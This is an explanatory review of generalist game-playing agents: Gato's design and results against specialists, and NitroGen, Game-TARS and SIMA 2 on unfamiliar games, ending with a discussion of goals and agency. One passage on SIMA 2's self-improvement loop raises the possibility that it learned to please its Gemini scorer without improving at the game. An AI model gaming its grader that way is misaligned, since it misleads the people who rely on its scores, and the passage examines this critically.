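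A higher average can also hide the tasks on which a model does worse. When *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared a language model trained by RL on several subjects with one trained only on mathematics, the broader model did better on 16 of 30 competition problems and worse on 11. For someone who needs one particular skill, the score for that skill is more useful than the average, since a generalist with a higher average may still be the worse choice.

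A shared network doesn't necessarily save the work of training specialists, either. Newt's demonstrations came from 200 specialists, and the recordings used to train the 2022 Atari generalists came from DQN networks that had each learned a single game. A shared network can save work later if it makes the next task easier to learn. Nauman and colleagues found that learning a new task took less experience when starting from their multi-task network than when starting from scratch.

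## Gato compared with specialists

Gato's tasks have far less in common than a set of tasks for one robot body. DeepMind trained Gato by behaviour cloning, which avoided many of the difficulties of training by reward on such varied tasks. Comparing Gato with specialists therefore often means comparing it with the agents it was trained to imitate.

### One code for words, screens and torques

Gato is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with 24 layers and about 1.2 billion weights. Like them, it predicts the next token in a sequence. A language model needs tokens only for text, but Reed and colleagues needed them for everything Gato observes or does:

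- **Text** becomes a sequence of word pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000, numbered from 0 to 31,999.
- **Images** become squares of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order. A small network inside Gato converts each square into a form that the transformer can process.
- **Button presses** and other discrete values become whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- **Joint torques**, joint angles and other continuous values fall into 1,024 equal bins between −1 and 1, numbered from 32,000 to 33,023.

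Suppose a robot's joint receives a torque of 0.3 on this scale, which is 65% of the way from −1 to 1. Since 0.65 × 1,024 = 665.6, the torque falls in bin 665 and becomes token 32,665. Each bin is only about 0.002 wide, so binning loses little precision.

Sensor readings can be much larger than 1, so they first go through a formula that compresses large values:

F(x) = sign(x) · log(100|x| + 1) / log(25,601)

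The formula converts a reading of 1 to 0.45 and a reading of 10 to 0.68. It preserves fine distinctions near zero but loses some among large values.

Gato uses the same token numbers for button presses and pieces of words. It has to use the context to produce the appropriate kind of output, and the software that runs it decodes each token according to the environment.

### What the training rewards and what it ignores

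Each time step in a recording becomes a run of observation tokens, then a separator, then the tokens of the action that the recorded player took. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

L(θ) = − Σ m(l) · log p(s_l | s₁, …, s_l₋₁)

Here s_l is the token at position l, and p is the probability Gato assigned to it given all the earlier tokens. The mask m(l) is 1 if the token is text or part of a recorded action, and 0 otherwise. For example, a recorded button press adds 0.69 to the loss if Gato assigned it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 if the probability was 0.9. Tokens for screen images and joint angles have a mask of 0, so they add nothing to the loss.

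Gato is quite different from MuZero and DreamerV3, which learn to predict the results of actions, because the mask on its loss means it is not directly trained to predict the next screen. It might still learn something about consequences if that helps it predict an expert's actions, but the design gives no reason to assume so.

On average, control data (recordings of games, simulated bodies and robots) makes up 85.3% of each of Gato's training batches, and text and captioned images make up the rest. Most of the control recordings come from RL agents, although the recordings come from more varied sources than the word "specialist" implies.

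| Control tasks | Number | Source of the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| DM Lab, a set of simulated 3D worlds | 254 | One RL agent trained on 18 levels together |
| DM Control Suite, simulated bodies, with variants | 110 | RL agents |
| Atari games, in two sets | 79 | An RL agent trained on each game |
| BabyAI, grid worlds with written instructions | 46 | A scripted program with access to hidden information |
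| Meta-World, a simulated robot arm | 45 | RL agents |
| Modular RL, walking bodies with some limbs removed | 38 | An RL agent trained on each body |

So for the largest group of tasks, Gato copied an agent that was already something of a generalist. The number of tasks also overstates their variety, because the 110 tasks in the Control Suite are about 30 tasks in several versions. The versions differ in whether the policy receives images or exact measurements and in how the software has altered the body.

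Reed and colleagues kept only episodes that scored at least 80% of the expert's return. Reward influences Gato only through this filter on its training data, so Gato doesn't use a game's score to learn whether its own moves were good.

### A demonstration and a short memory

A robot arm in Meta-World looks much the same whether its task is to open a drawer or press a button. Gato has no separate input that identifies the task, so it learned to identify the task from examples. A quarter of its training sequences begin with an extract from another episode of the same task. Half of these extracts come from the end of an episode, so they often show the finished result.

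In the control tests, Gato by default received up to 1,024 tokens from the start of a successful demonstration. The software then added the environment's first observation, and the usual loop began. Gato produced each action one token at a time, and the software decoded it for the environment.

Gato's context window, the stretch of tokens it can take into account at once, is also 1,024 tokens long. The paper's supplement gives the length of a sequence as

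L = T(k + m + n + 1 + A)

where T is the number of time steps, and each step contains k text tokens, m image squares, n other observed values, one separator and A action tokens. Its worked example is an image of 80 by 64 pixels, which contains 5 × 4 = 20 squares. An Atari step with an image of that size would need 20 + 1 + 1 = 22 tokens, since there is no text and the action is a single button choice. Dividing 1,024 by 22 gives 46 whole steps. At the twelve actions a second that Bellemare and colleagues used, that is less than four seconds of play. Larger images would leave room for even less, and at the Atari's full resolution only seven steps would fit.

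During tests, Gato also had an extra memory that carried over some information from earlier parts of the sequence. Reed and colleagues found it useful, although they hadn't used it in training. Even so, Gato probably couldn't learn much from a long series of failures in a game, because much of the detail of its first attempt would be gone by the time it had tried a second approach.

Gato had even less context when it controlled the real robot arm. The arm needs 20 commands a second, and a large network takes time to compute each one, so Reed and colleagues shortened the context to a length of 1, presumably a single time step. Gato then worked much like a reflex, mapping the current camera images and joint positions to a movement. It could still correct mistakes visible in the current image, but it had no record of what it had already tried.

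### Scores on the tasks it copied

Reed and colleagues report that Gato reached more than 50% of the expert score on over 450 of its 604 tasks. The denominator is slightly misleading because only simulated control tasks have an expert score of this kind. The paper's tables list 596 control tasks, one of them on a real robot, and 8 datasets of text and images. Counting only the 595 simulated control tasks raises the proportion from about 75% to about 76%.

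The mix of tasks affects the result more, since a different selection could have made the same network look much better or much worse. Gato averaged 91.4% of the expert score in DM Lab, which supplies 254 of the tasks, but only 30.9% on the main set of 51 Atari games. If Gato scored above 50% on every DM Lab task, it needed to do so on only 197 of the other 341 tasks (58%) to reach its overall total.

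Gato passed 80% on nearly all the BabyAI levels, but on only 18 of the 30 standard Control Suite tasks. On BabyAI's hardest level it scored 75%, while two earlier systems trained only on that level scored 77% and 90%. On Atari, Gato was usually far behind the experts, but many of those experts play much better than people do, so it still reached the average human score on 23 of the 51 games.

These scores are good evidence that Gato can act effectively in environments it has learned about. They are weaker evidence that its behaviour is directed at winning, because a policy that had only learned which movement goes with which screen would score just as well as long as the environment stayed the same. Telling the two apart would require testing Gato after changing the environment in a way that the training recordings don't cover.

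### The same network with fewer things to learn

Reed and colleagues trained a network of the same size and design as Gato on only the 51 Atari games, which makes it possible to measure how much performance Gato loses by covering more tasks. The Atari network beat the average human on 44 games, compared with Gato's 23. In the other seven games, the experts that supplied the training recordings scored below the human average. The Atari network therefore beat the average human in every game where the recordings contained play that good, so imitation itself is unlikely to explain Gato's lower scores.

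Reed and colleagues think the gap suggests that a larger Gato would do better, and say they kept the model small so it could control a robot in real time. Limited capacity is a plausible explanation, but Gato may also have trained on too little Atari data. These games made up only 9.5% of its training batches, so if the two networks trained for equally long, the Atari network saw about ten times as many examples from them. Interference between tasks, a familiar problem when one network learns many games by reward, could also have contributed. Separating these causes would have required a larger Gato, or an Atari network trained on no more Atari data than Gato was.

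The Atari network is a specialist only in a loose sense, since it plays 51 games. The comparison shows that a network of this size could learn to play those games much better when it didn't also have to learn hundreds of tasks of other kinds, but it doesn't show that each game needs its own network.

Reed and colleagues trained a separate RL expert on each of the 50 Meta-World tasks, then used the experts' recordings to train a single network with 79 million weights, about a fifteenth of Gato's size. It succeeded in 96.6% of attempts on average. As far as they knew, no single network had come so close to 100% on this set before. This success rate can't be compared directly with Gato's Meta-World scores, which are percentages of an expert's return. But it does show that a small network can learn 50 related skills by imitation with little loss in performance.

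Neither comparison has much bearing on agency. The broad and narrow networks learned by the same method from similar recordings, so an argument that imitation can't produce an agent would apply to all of them. If playing Atari well were enough to make a network an agent, the Atari-only network would have a stronger case than Gato, despite being less general.

### Stacking blocks with a real arm

In the robot tests, a basket contains a red, a green and a blue block, and the robot has 20 seconds to put the red one on the blue one. The blocks have awkward shapes, some much harder to stack than others. The generalisation test uses five sets of blocks whose shapes never appeared in the training data. Reed and colleagues ran Gato 200 times on each set and compared it with an earlier network trained only to stack, also by behaviour cloning.

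| Set of unfamiliar shapes | Gato | Stacking specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5% | 23% |
| 2 | 33% | 39.3% |
| 3 | 50.5% | 39.3% |
| 4 | 76.5% | 77.5% |
| 5 | 66.5% | 66% |
| Average | 50.2% | 49% |

A difference of 1.2 percentage points over about a thousand attempts could easily be due to chance, so the result is best treated as a draw. In a second test, the networks could train on the shapes they would later stack. An earlier version of Gato averaged 75.6% and the specialist 74.6%, although each was clearly better on some sets.

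Gato stacked blocks about as well as a network trained only on stacking, while keeping its other skills in the same weights. This is a better result for the generalist than its Atari scores, but training on hundreds of other tasks gave it no visible advantage at stacking. Gato can do more than replay recorded movements, since it has to fit its grip to blocks with shapes it hasn't seen. Evidence that it is pursuing the goal of a stack could come from seeing how it responds when somebody knocks the red block away halfway through.

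### Four tasks kept out of training

The paper's main hypothesis is that a generalist can learn new tasks from little extra data. To test it, Reed and colleagues removed four tasks from the training data, then fine-tuned the network on between 1 and 1,000 demonstrations of each. They would have preferred to put demonstrations in the network's prompt without changing its weights, but an informative demonstration was too long to fit.

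"A Generalist Agent" compares four starting points for learning held-out tasks, using a version of Gato with 364 million weights to save computing time. One network was trained on everything except the held-out tasks, one only on tasks from the same family, and one only on text and images. The fourth started with random weights, to show how much a network can learn from the demonstrations alone.

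In cartpole swing-up, a cart moves back and forth to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. Training on everything gave the best results, followed by training on other Control Suite tasks. Text and images didn't help.

**Assembly** is a Meta-World task for the simulated arm. Training on all the data again worked best, by a smaller margin but at every number of demonstrations. Training only on text and images gave worse results than starting from random weights.

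In one DM Lab level, the player must pick up green apples before a gold one. Training on other DM Lab levels brought the network close to the maximum reward of 19, so data from other environments could raise the score only slightly. Text and images did help on this level. Reed and colleagues suggest that DM Lab's scenes look natural enough for a network to benefit from having learned to describe photographs.

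None of the pretrained networks helped with the Atari game Boxing, and random weights seemed to work better than any of them. Reed and colleagues suspect that Boxing looks too different from the other data. If so, even games for the same console with the same controls can be too different to help, because one of the networks had trained on dozens of other Atari games.

Training on all of Gato's data beat training on related tasks alone in two of four cases. Those two cases are the best evidence that Gato's breadth helps, because the comparison includes a network trained only on the same family of tasks. However, they are only two tasks, and neither uses images. Differences in how the training data was filtered or weighted might also matter more than breadth.

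Reed and colleagues then gave the full-sized Gato a new task on the real robot. Every stacking demonstration in its original training showed the red block going on the blue one. For the new task, a person used a 3D mouse to record 500 demonstrations of putting the blue block on the green one, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes. After fine-tuning on them, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts. A network that started from random weights succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%. It moved towards the blue block and sometimes lifted it onto the green one, but it almost never left a stable stack.

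The very large gap shows that Gato's earlier training helped with the new task, but not which part of that training helped. Gato had already learned from thousands of recordings of the same arm stacking blocks, while the other network had never controlled an arm. A network trained only to put red on blue, then fine-tuned on the same 500 demonstrations, might have done as well as Gato. Without that comparison, the result is more direct evidence that practice at stacking helped than that practice at Atari and conversation did.

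In all these experiments, a person chose the new task, collected the demonstrations and ran the fine-tuning. The experiments measure how well Gato's weights serve as a starting point for a new policy. They don't test whether Gato can detect that its situation has changed and adapt its behavior, a question that matters more for the causal definition of agency.

### "The Game is Over"

DeepMind announced Gato on 12 May 2022. Two days later Nando de Freitas, the paper's last-named author, replied on Twitter to an opinion piece arguing that Gato brought DeepMind no closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the broad abilities of a person. He wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI* printed his posts in full.

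De Freitas meant more by "scale" than a larger network. His list of remaining problems included safety, speed, better memory, more kinds of input and "innovative data". He thought solving them would lead to AGI and that further philosophy about symbols was unnecessary. This broader meaning makes his claim more reasonable than its slogan, but also harder to test, because many future discoveries would fit the prediction if new kinds of memory and data count as scaling.

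The journalist whose piece had provoked him compared Gato to a console that stores 600 games, rather than a single game that can be played in 600 ways. He saw Gato as a neat bundle of narrow models. The Next Web also quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who found in Gato "moments of brilliance coupled with absolute discomprehension". The paper itself says that Gato's replies in conversation are often superficial or wrong.

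De Freitas's evidence came from Reed and colleagues, who compared networks with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion weights and found that the larger ones did better after the same amount of training data. The trend is clear, but it has only three points and concerns tasks that were in the training data, so it can't show that a much larger network would handle unfamiliar games. Gato was small enough to leave room for growth. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one participant estimated its training cost at about $49,000, based on 256 chips running for four days at $2 per chip-hour, and put the cost of PaLM, a large Google language model of the time, at more than $11 million.

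### Does Gato add anything to the specialists?

Gato has one set of weights and no separate models inside it, so the console comparison is literally wrong. A more careful version of the objection treats Gato as a distillation of specialists, meaning one network trained to reproduce their behaviour. Building Gato first requires recordings of the specialists, which usually means training them. If Gato then plays most of their games less well and learns new tasks no faster, its owner might do better to keep the specialists and write a short program that picks the right one. For a new task, the owner could fine-tune whichever specialist seemed closest.

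This is a strong objection to Gato's usefulness, and the paper doesn't test it. On the blue-on-green task, for example, the obvious specialist to fine-tune was the policy that had produced the red-on-blue recordings, and on cartpole swing-up it was an expert at another Control Suite task. Reed and colleagues compared Gato with networks of their own design that had trained on less data or started from random weights, but not with a fine-tuned specialist on these tasks.

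*A Generalist Agent* plots internal activity from the middle of Gato's network during 11 tasks as points on a two-dimensional map. Points from the same task formed clusters, clusters from similar tasks lay near each other, and tasks that involve actions were separate from text. These clusters are weak evidence that Gato stores its skills separately, because any network that can tell its tasks apart would probably produce such a map, whether or not it reuses skills between them. The held-out cartpole task also landed beside another task from its own family, as one would expect if Gato represents similar tasks in similar ways.

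Claiming that Gato can never be more than its sources takes the objection too far. The paper contains several replies, most of them written before the public argument began.

Gato was trained by imitation for simplicity. Reed and colleagues say that a network like Gato could also learn by RL, either from recordings or from fresh experience, and they suggest that RL or greater capacity might close the gap with the Atari experts. Scaled Q-learning gives some support to the suggestion about RL, since its shared network outperformed the players it had learned from. However, that result favours generalists trained on rewards, whereas Gato was trained to imitate.

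"A Generalist Agent" also argues that a single sequence model can learn from any data that can be written as tokens, so it needs fewer hand-designed parts for each task. A collection of specialist models can't learn from captioned photographs or pages of text. In 2022 this advantage was mostly unproven, since training on text and images made no difference to performance on one held-out task and harmed it on another. Later robot models have relied much more heavily on text and image data.

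Distillation can produce an agent that works where the original specialist can't. The program that produced Gato's BabyAI recordings solves levels using information that the player isn't supposed to have, so it would be useless wherever that information was missing. Gato learned from the recordings to solve most of the same levels using ordinary observations. Distillation can also help when the original system is too slow to run or when its owner will share only recordings.

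The distillation objection seems right about most of what the 2022 experiments measured but wrong about the method itself. The benefits on cartpole and assembly are small but real exceptions. The objection also concerns generality much more than agency. A collection of specialists with a program that chooses among them would still map observations to actions, so it would be a policy in Van Roy's sense. If AlphaGo is an agent, combining it with a Breakout player doesn't change that. Distillation counts against Gato's agency only on accounts like Butlin's, where it matters that a system learned from the results of its own actions.

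### Mimicry, planning and changing bodies

Participants in the LessWrong discussion disagreed about whether Gato can plan. One argued that it only mimics because, unlike the Dreamer systems, it can't simulate the results of several possible actions and use them to extend its abilities. Another replied that a network that has learned to predict good actions one step at a time may also have learned to plan, and that a system with fixed weights can still learn within its context. The first answered that a window of about a thousand tokens is too short for such learning to last.

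We can't tell from Gato's scores whether it plans ahead. One of its training tasks is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Planning is the natural way to solve it. But Gato learned from recordings of an agent that was already good at Sokoban, so it might recognise safe pushes without working out where they lead. To find out, researchers would have to look inside the network or test it on puzzles where familiar-looking pushes fail.

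The argument about memory is stronger, at least for long tasks. Forty-six Atari steps may be enough to see which way a ball is moving or notice that a button no longer works, but they aren't enough to compare two strategies that each take a minute.

Gato's training comes closest to the causal test of Kenton and colleagues in the Control Suite, where it included a set of altered bodies. The software changed the strength and stiffness of the joints and the size and density of the body parts, by 5 to 10% in one version and by 20 to 40% in another, so the same command has different effects on different bodies. A policy given its last few commands and their results could estimate the strength of its joints and adjust, which is the kind of adaptation the causal definition requires.

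Success on these tasks wouldn't prove that Gato does this, because one cautious gait might work on all the bodies. A better experiment would use one body, reverse the effect of a joint command partway through an episode, and check whether Gato's commands reverse too. If they did, and if they stopped depending on the joint once it no longer affected the outcome, we would have a reason to call Gato an agent other than its resemblance to the experts it copied.

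## Shared game-playing models on unfamiliar games

Reed and colleagues tested Gato on new tasks by training it further, because a useful demonstration was too long for its context window. Later models play commercial video games with the same controls as people, and researchers have tested some of them on games absent from their training. This section covers NitroGen, which learned to play by copying players in online videos; Game-TARS, which acts only through a keyboard and mouse; and SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind built from its Gemini language model.

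### What a test holds out

A test can keep back anything from a single level to an entire game, and the claim it supports changes accordingly.

| What is new | What stays the same | What success is evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| A level or map | Rules, controls and aim | The policy hasn't just memorised a layout |
| A mode of the same game | Appearance and most controls | The policy can cope with changed rules, rewards or opponents |
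| A task in a known game | The world and how it works | The policy can put familiar skills to a new use |
| A whole game | Perhaps only the interface | Some of the policy's skill isn't tied to one game |

New levels are worth testing because repeating the same level can't show whether a model learned the game's rule or just remembered the answers. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) has chat models play a game repeatedly, either with the same details each time or with new details that follow the same hidden rule. In one game, Claude Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tested every new boss's preferences from scratch.

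A version of Breakout in which the ball passes straight through the bricks would be a new mode. Luo and colleagues cite Atari experiments from 2018 in which even a change of mode made a trained policy fail. They also distinguish new tasks from new games, and count the held-out side quests used to test Gamer, a 2026 model, as new tasks.

A whole new game seems the hardest test, though its difficulty depends on how much it differs from the training games. If a training game and the new game both involve walking to a tree and chopping it down, a policy could succeed in the new one without working out any new rules. What success shows also depends on whether researchers train the model on the new game before the test, as they did with Gato and the Multi-Game Decision Transformer. Success after such training shows that the model is a good starting point for learning the game, while "zero-shot"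 success, which involves no such training, shows that the model can already do something in it.

### Copying players from video

Behaviour cloning needs a record of what the player pressed, and most gameplay videos show only the screen. But some players add a small picture of a gamepad that lights up as they press buttons. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected 71,000 hours of such videos and trained a network to read the buttons and joysticks from the picture. In a test on six games, the network got the buttons right in 96% of frames and was somewhat less accurate about the joysticks.

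They then masked the on-screen gamepad, because otherwise the model could have seen the actions it had to predict. They also discarded stretches in which the player did little, which had made the model predict "do nothing" too often. This left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games. The hours are spread very unevenly, though. Fifteen games have over 1,000 hours each and together make up more than a third of the data.

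NitroGen receives one image of the screen and outputs the next 16 steps of gamepad input. Each step has an on or off value for each of 16 buttons and four numbers for the positions of the two joysticks. Adding past frames to the input didn't help. The model doesn't accept instructions, so Magne and colleagues chose test tasks in which the opening screen makes it fairly clear what to do.

The main test of NitroGen has 30 tasks in ten games. Without further training on particular games, NitroGen completed a fair number of the tasks. It did about as well in games that generate a new level each time as in games with fixed layouts, parts of which it may have seen in training. This suggests that it hadn't simply memorised the layouts, but the comparison is imprecise because with 15 attempts per game, one extra success raises a game's score by almost seven percentage points. The test also pauses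 the game while the model computes its next move, so it doesn't show whether NitroGen could keep up at normal speed.

To test NitroGen on entirely new games, Magne and colleagues left one game out of training, then fine-tuned the model on a limited set of recordings of that game. They compared it with a network of the same design that started from random weights and trained on the same recordings with the same computing budget. They did this for two games, a 3D action role-playing game and a roguelike, which has randomly generated levels and is seen from above at an angle.

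The paper's headline improvement of "up to 52%" is a relative gain over training from scratch, and it is the largest gain for any type of task when both networks had 30 hours of recordings. If the network trained from scratch completed 25% of its attempts, a 52% relative gain would raise that to 38%. When Magne and colleagues varied the amount of data, the average relative gain was only 10%, which would raise 25% to 27.5%.

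Training on a thousand games helped NitroGen learn a new one, though the gain was usually modest. The baseline had the same design, recordings and budget, so we can attribute the gain to the earlier training. But neither this test nor the 30-task test shows how well NitroGen plays a game it has never seen, because this one fine-tuned the model on the new game, and the 30-task test, which involved no fine-tuning, did not exclude its games from training.

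### One set of controls for every program

*Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed research group, describes a model that acts on the computer only by moving the mouse a certain amount, clicking a mouse button, or pressing keys. Unlike a gamepad, which works for many games but not for a spreadsheet, a mouse and keyboard can operate nearly any computer program, so recordings from games, websites and office software can all go into the same training set in the same format.

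Such low-level actions create a problem for behaviour cloning. Game-TARS acts every 50 to 100 milliseconds, but people rarely change what they are doing that often, so over 90% of the recorded actions repeat the one before. A network could predict most of them by copying the previous action and ignoring the screen, and it would learn very little about when to change actions, such as when to stop walking and jump.

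The training rule reduces the weight of repeated actions:

L = − Σ ωₜ · log P(aₜ | Hₜ), where ωₜ = γ^(kₜ − 1)

Hₜ is everything the model has seen and done up to that point, and kₜ is how many steps in a row the action has stayed the same. ByteDance set γ to ½. Suppose a player holds "forward" for four steps and then jumps. The weights are 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and 1, so the jump accounts for 35% of the total weight instead of 20%.

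Game-TARS also writes out reasoning before it acts, but only when there is something to decide. To get examples of this reasoning, ByteDance asked players to think aloud, commenting on at least three key moments a minute, and transcribed the speech. The alternative was to have a language model guess afterwards what a player had been thinking, which *Game-TARS* describes as difficult and inefficient.

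Game-TARS was trained on over 500 billion tokens, including picture captions, questions about images, recordings of people using other software, and more than 20,000 hours of gameplay. In Minecraft, it had about twice the success rate of the best earlier specialist model. *Game-TARS* lists Minecraft separately from its unseen environments, so this wasn't a held-out test, but the result suggests that a generalist with enough data can beat specialists at the game they were trained for. When trained on less than 10 billion tokens, the keyboard-and-mouse version did no better than a model with higher-level actions such as "drag from here to there".

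The unseen environments included ViZDoom (a first-person shooter), MiniWorld (simple simulated 3D spaces) and games played in a web browser. Game-TARS outscored GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 in ViZDoom, and ByteDance says its generality in unfamiliar 3D web games is close to that of people new to those games. The comparison with the chat models is less impressive than it sounds, because they presumably had far less practice at playing through a keyboard and mouse, and their developers have since released much stronger models. The comparison with newcomers is more informative about how well Game-TARS handles unfamiliar games.

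*HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026) notes that policies trained on many games, including NitroGen, often lose precision and become unreliable on long tasks. HiSTEVE plays only Minecraft, and combines a single policy with a chat model that chooses the subtasks. Luo and colleagues report that it averaged 85% on four families of Minecraft tasks, compared with 65% for an earlier system. This isn't a direct comparison with Game-TARS, so we can't tell from the two systems' results whether the best Minecraft player today is a specialist or a generalist.

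### Adding a language model's knowledge

DeepMind's first SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent), introduced in 2024, followed hundreds of short instructions, such as "go to the campfire", in a range of 3D games. It learned language entirely from the labels on its training data, so it could do little with words that weren't in those labels.

The SIMA Team's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes the successor, which starts from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of the Gemini language model. It sees the screen, receives an instruction, and writes text that ordinary software converts into key presses and mouse movements. It can also write out its reasoning and talk to the user. When a user asked it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it worked out that this meant the red house and walked there.

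Most of the training data is human play from ten environments: seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim, and three research worlds. In some sessions, one person gave live instructions while another played. The SIMA Team preferred this to having players describe their own recordings afterwards, because those descriptions may not match what the player was trying to do. A larger Gemini model added reasoning and dialogue to a small set of examples. Finally, the model was trained with RL, which rewarded it for completing tasks that software could check.

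In the training environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA and came close to experienced human players. These tests started from saved positions that weren't in the training data. To test SIMA 2 on entirely new games, the SIMA Team used ASKA, a Viking survival game, and 50 Minecraft tasks from the MineDojo test suite. The team did not fine-tune SIMA 2 on either beforehand.

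SIMA 2 beat its predecessor by more than 10% (presumably percentage points) in both games. In Minecraft, it completed 26 of the 50 kinds of task, while the first SIMA completed two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. The 26 seems to include every kind of task that SIMA 2 completed at least once, so it doesn't imply a 52% success rate.

For comparison, the SIMA Team recruited people who played video games but had never played Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts, with written notes on the controls and rules, they succeeded at about 19% of selected Minecraft tasks and 32% of selected ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team concludes that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a person meeting the game for the first time. First attempts are the most favourable point of comparison for SIMA 2, since people learned the basics of a game within two or three tasks. When people failed, it was more often because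 they ran out of time, while SIMA 2 failed because it explored badly.

Neither Minecraft nor ASKA was completely unfamiliar. Gemini's training data included material about Minecraft from the internet, and the SIMA Team chose the game partly to test whether the model could use that information to act. ASKA came out only in June 2024, so Gemini's training data probably contained much less about it. But Valheim, one of the games used to train SIMA 2, is also about Vikings gathering wood and building shelters. SIMA 2's success in ASKA is therefore good evidence that it can recognise a campfire drawn in a new style and navigate a new menu, but weaker evidence that it can work out new rules.

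A looser test used The Gunk, a story-driven game in which the player clears slime with a suction device. SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person giving it instructions. It inferred how to use the device from the on-screen words "absorb" and "hold".

Knowledge of the world isn't enough to play these games well. The SIMA Team also tested Gemini models with no gameplay training on the games in the training set. Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of the tasks and the larger Pro model at 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. The first SIMA had plenty of practice but little knowledge of the world, and it did badly in new games. SIMA 2 has both, which probably explains much of its advantage, although its RL training may have helped too.

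Gameplay training lowered SIMA 2's scores, compared with the original Flash-Lite, by 8.4% on a coding test, 15.4% on competition mathematics and 19.5% on difficult science questions. The SIMA Team calls this a minor regression, but a drop of almost a fifth on science questions would matter to anyone who wanted one model both to play games and to answer such questions.

### Learning a new game by playing it

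The SIMA Team tried to have SIMA 2 improve at new games by playing them, as people do. Given a view of the game, one Gemini model generates a task. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. SIMA 2 then trains on its own scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

SIMA 2 started with a fixed list of tasks in the game ASKA, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. It initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for hours.

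Since a Gemini model gave the scores, SIMA 2 could have learned to get higher scores without getting better at ASKA. A second experiment makes this less likely. After training on tasks that Gemini proposed, SIMA 2 got much further through the game's sequence of buildings and tools than before, and built a shelter within an hour. A person was giving it instructions at the time, but whether it built the shelter doesn't depend on Gemini's scoring.

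By then, ASKA was no longer a held-out game. The SIMA Team tested transfer separately in worlds generated by Genie 3, a DeepMind model that produces explorable scenes from a description. SIMA 2 practised finding things in city scenes, then looked for things in natural landscapes it hadn't practised in. Its scores rose on most of the new tasks. This is evidence that the practice taught it something about searching generally, at least in scenes generated by Genie 3.

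### What carries over from one game to another

All three designs combine many kinds of training data, so it is hard to tell which experience helps with which new game. The most systematic evidence comes from *Scaling in Games*, a 2026 study by Kuan Zhang and colleagues, which Luo and colleagues summarise. The study compared 120 configurations of continued pretraining, in which a model already trained on general data trains further on large amounts of gameplay. The configurations differed in the amount of data, the variety of game worlds and the size of the model.

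More data made the models better at the worlds they trained on. More variety helped with new worlds similar to those, but did little for very different ones. Early in training, the models improved across all sorts of worlds, apparently because they were learning the interface. Later, they improved only on the training worlds and similar ones.

This makes sense because moving the mouse to look around is useful in thousands of games, while knowing which rocks contain iron is useful in one game and perhaps in others modeled on it. The finding also suggests that some zero-shot results may be less impressive than they seem, since a model can look far better than an untrained one in a new game merely because it knows how to walk and open menus.

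Interface skills alone aren't enough to play an unfamiliar game well, however. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) describes an experiment with seven copies of a small model, one trained on each possible combination of combat, traversal (running and climbing) and dodging games. Each copy was tested on three unfamiliar games, one of each kind. Models without combat training scored zero in the combat test, a shooting game. In the other two games, models that lacked the matching kind of training did little better than random play.

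When the training included traversal games, the models did worse at the dodging game, where they kept running forward and fell. The habit of running forward seems to be the cause, rather than reduced practice at dodging. The traversal games took up half of the gameplay data, but adding combat games reduced the share of dodging by the same amount without the same drop in performance. Each model played each game only ten times, which is enough to notice a score of zero but too few to measure small differences.

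If related experience matters, one remedy is to produce more of it. *Player-1* (2026) describes a model trained on recorded play and then by RL in synthetic games. Luo and colleagues report that after training in 16 of these games, the model succeeded at 38.3% of a set of Minecraft tasks, while the best system they compared it with succeeded at 12.6%. *Player-1* presents this as improvement beyond the games used for RL, which is a weaker claim than saying Minecraft was entirely new to the model.

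Luo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yi and colleagues in which a model learned to play browser games from hand-written programs that played two or three of them. In two new games, the model completed the first task in 26 and 24 of 30 attempts, compared with 19 and 12 for the best baselines. On a harder second task, it made clearly more progress than the baseline in one game and slightly less in the other. Training on even a few games can therefore be enough when the new game is similar and the task is short.

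### Following instructions and having a goal

NitroGen and SIMA 2 may both approach and attack a monster. SIMA 2 does so because someone asked it to, while NitroGen does so because players usually attack when the screen looks like that. Does this difference matter for whether they have goals?

A system can have a goal without taking instructions. AlphaGo takes none, and few systems are easier to describe as trying to achieve something. But AlphaGo's training rewarded it for one outcome, while NitroGen copied 818 video makers who wanted different things. Some wanted to finish quickly, others presumably wanted to explore or show off, and NitroGen never learned which of them wanted what. In a boss fight, nearly all of them want to win, so "it is trying to win" predicts NitroGen's behaviour well. In an open field with a cave on one side and a village on the other, no single goal predicts what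 it will do, and "it does what players tend to do here" is probably the best description we can give.

We can load the same saved game twice and give SIMA 2 a different instruction each time. If SIMA 2 goes to the cave when asked for coal and to the village when asked for a bed, the instruction explains the difference, since the scene is the same. By the standard of Orseau and colleagues, this favours a goal-based description, because one short description ("it is trying to do what it was asked") covers many behaviours that a device description would have to list one by one. SIMA 2 also has the form that the theorem of Richens and colleagues requires, since it accepts different goals within one environment, which NitroGen doesn't do regardless of how many games it can play.

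A policy that follows instructions might only have learned that "wood" goes with walking to a tree and clicking, without representing the wood as its goal. Some of the SIMA Team's tests are relevant here because they allow only a limited number of further actions once the task is complete. A policy that merely continued skilled play would keep chopping and could exceed the limit. But SIMA 2's training included examples of standing still after finishing, so it may have learned to stop by copying them. A better test would be to put the wood in the agent's inventory before it reaches the tree and see whether it still chops.

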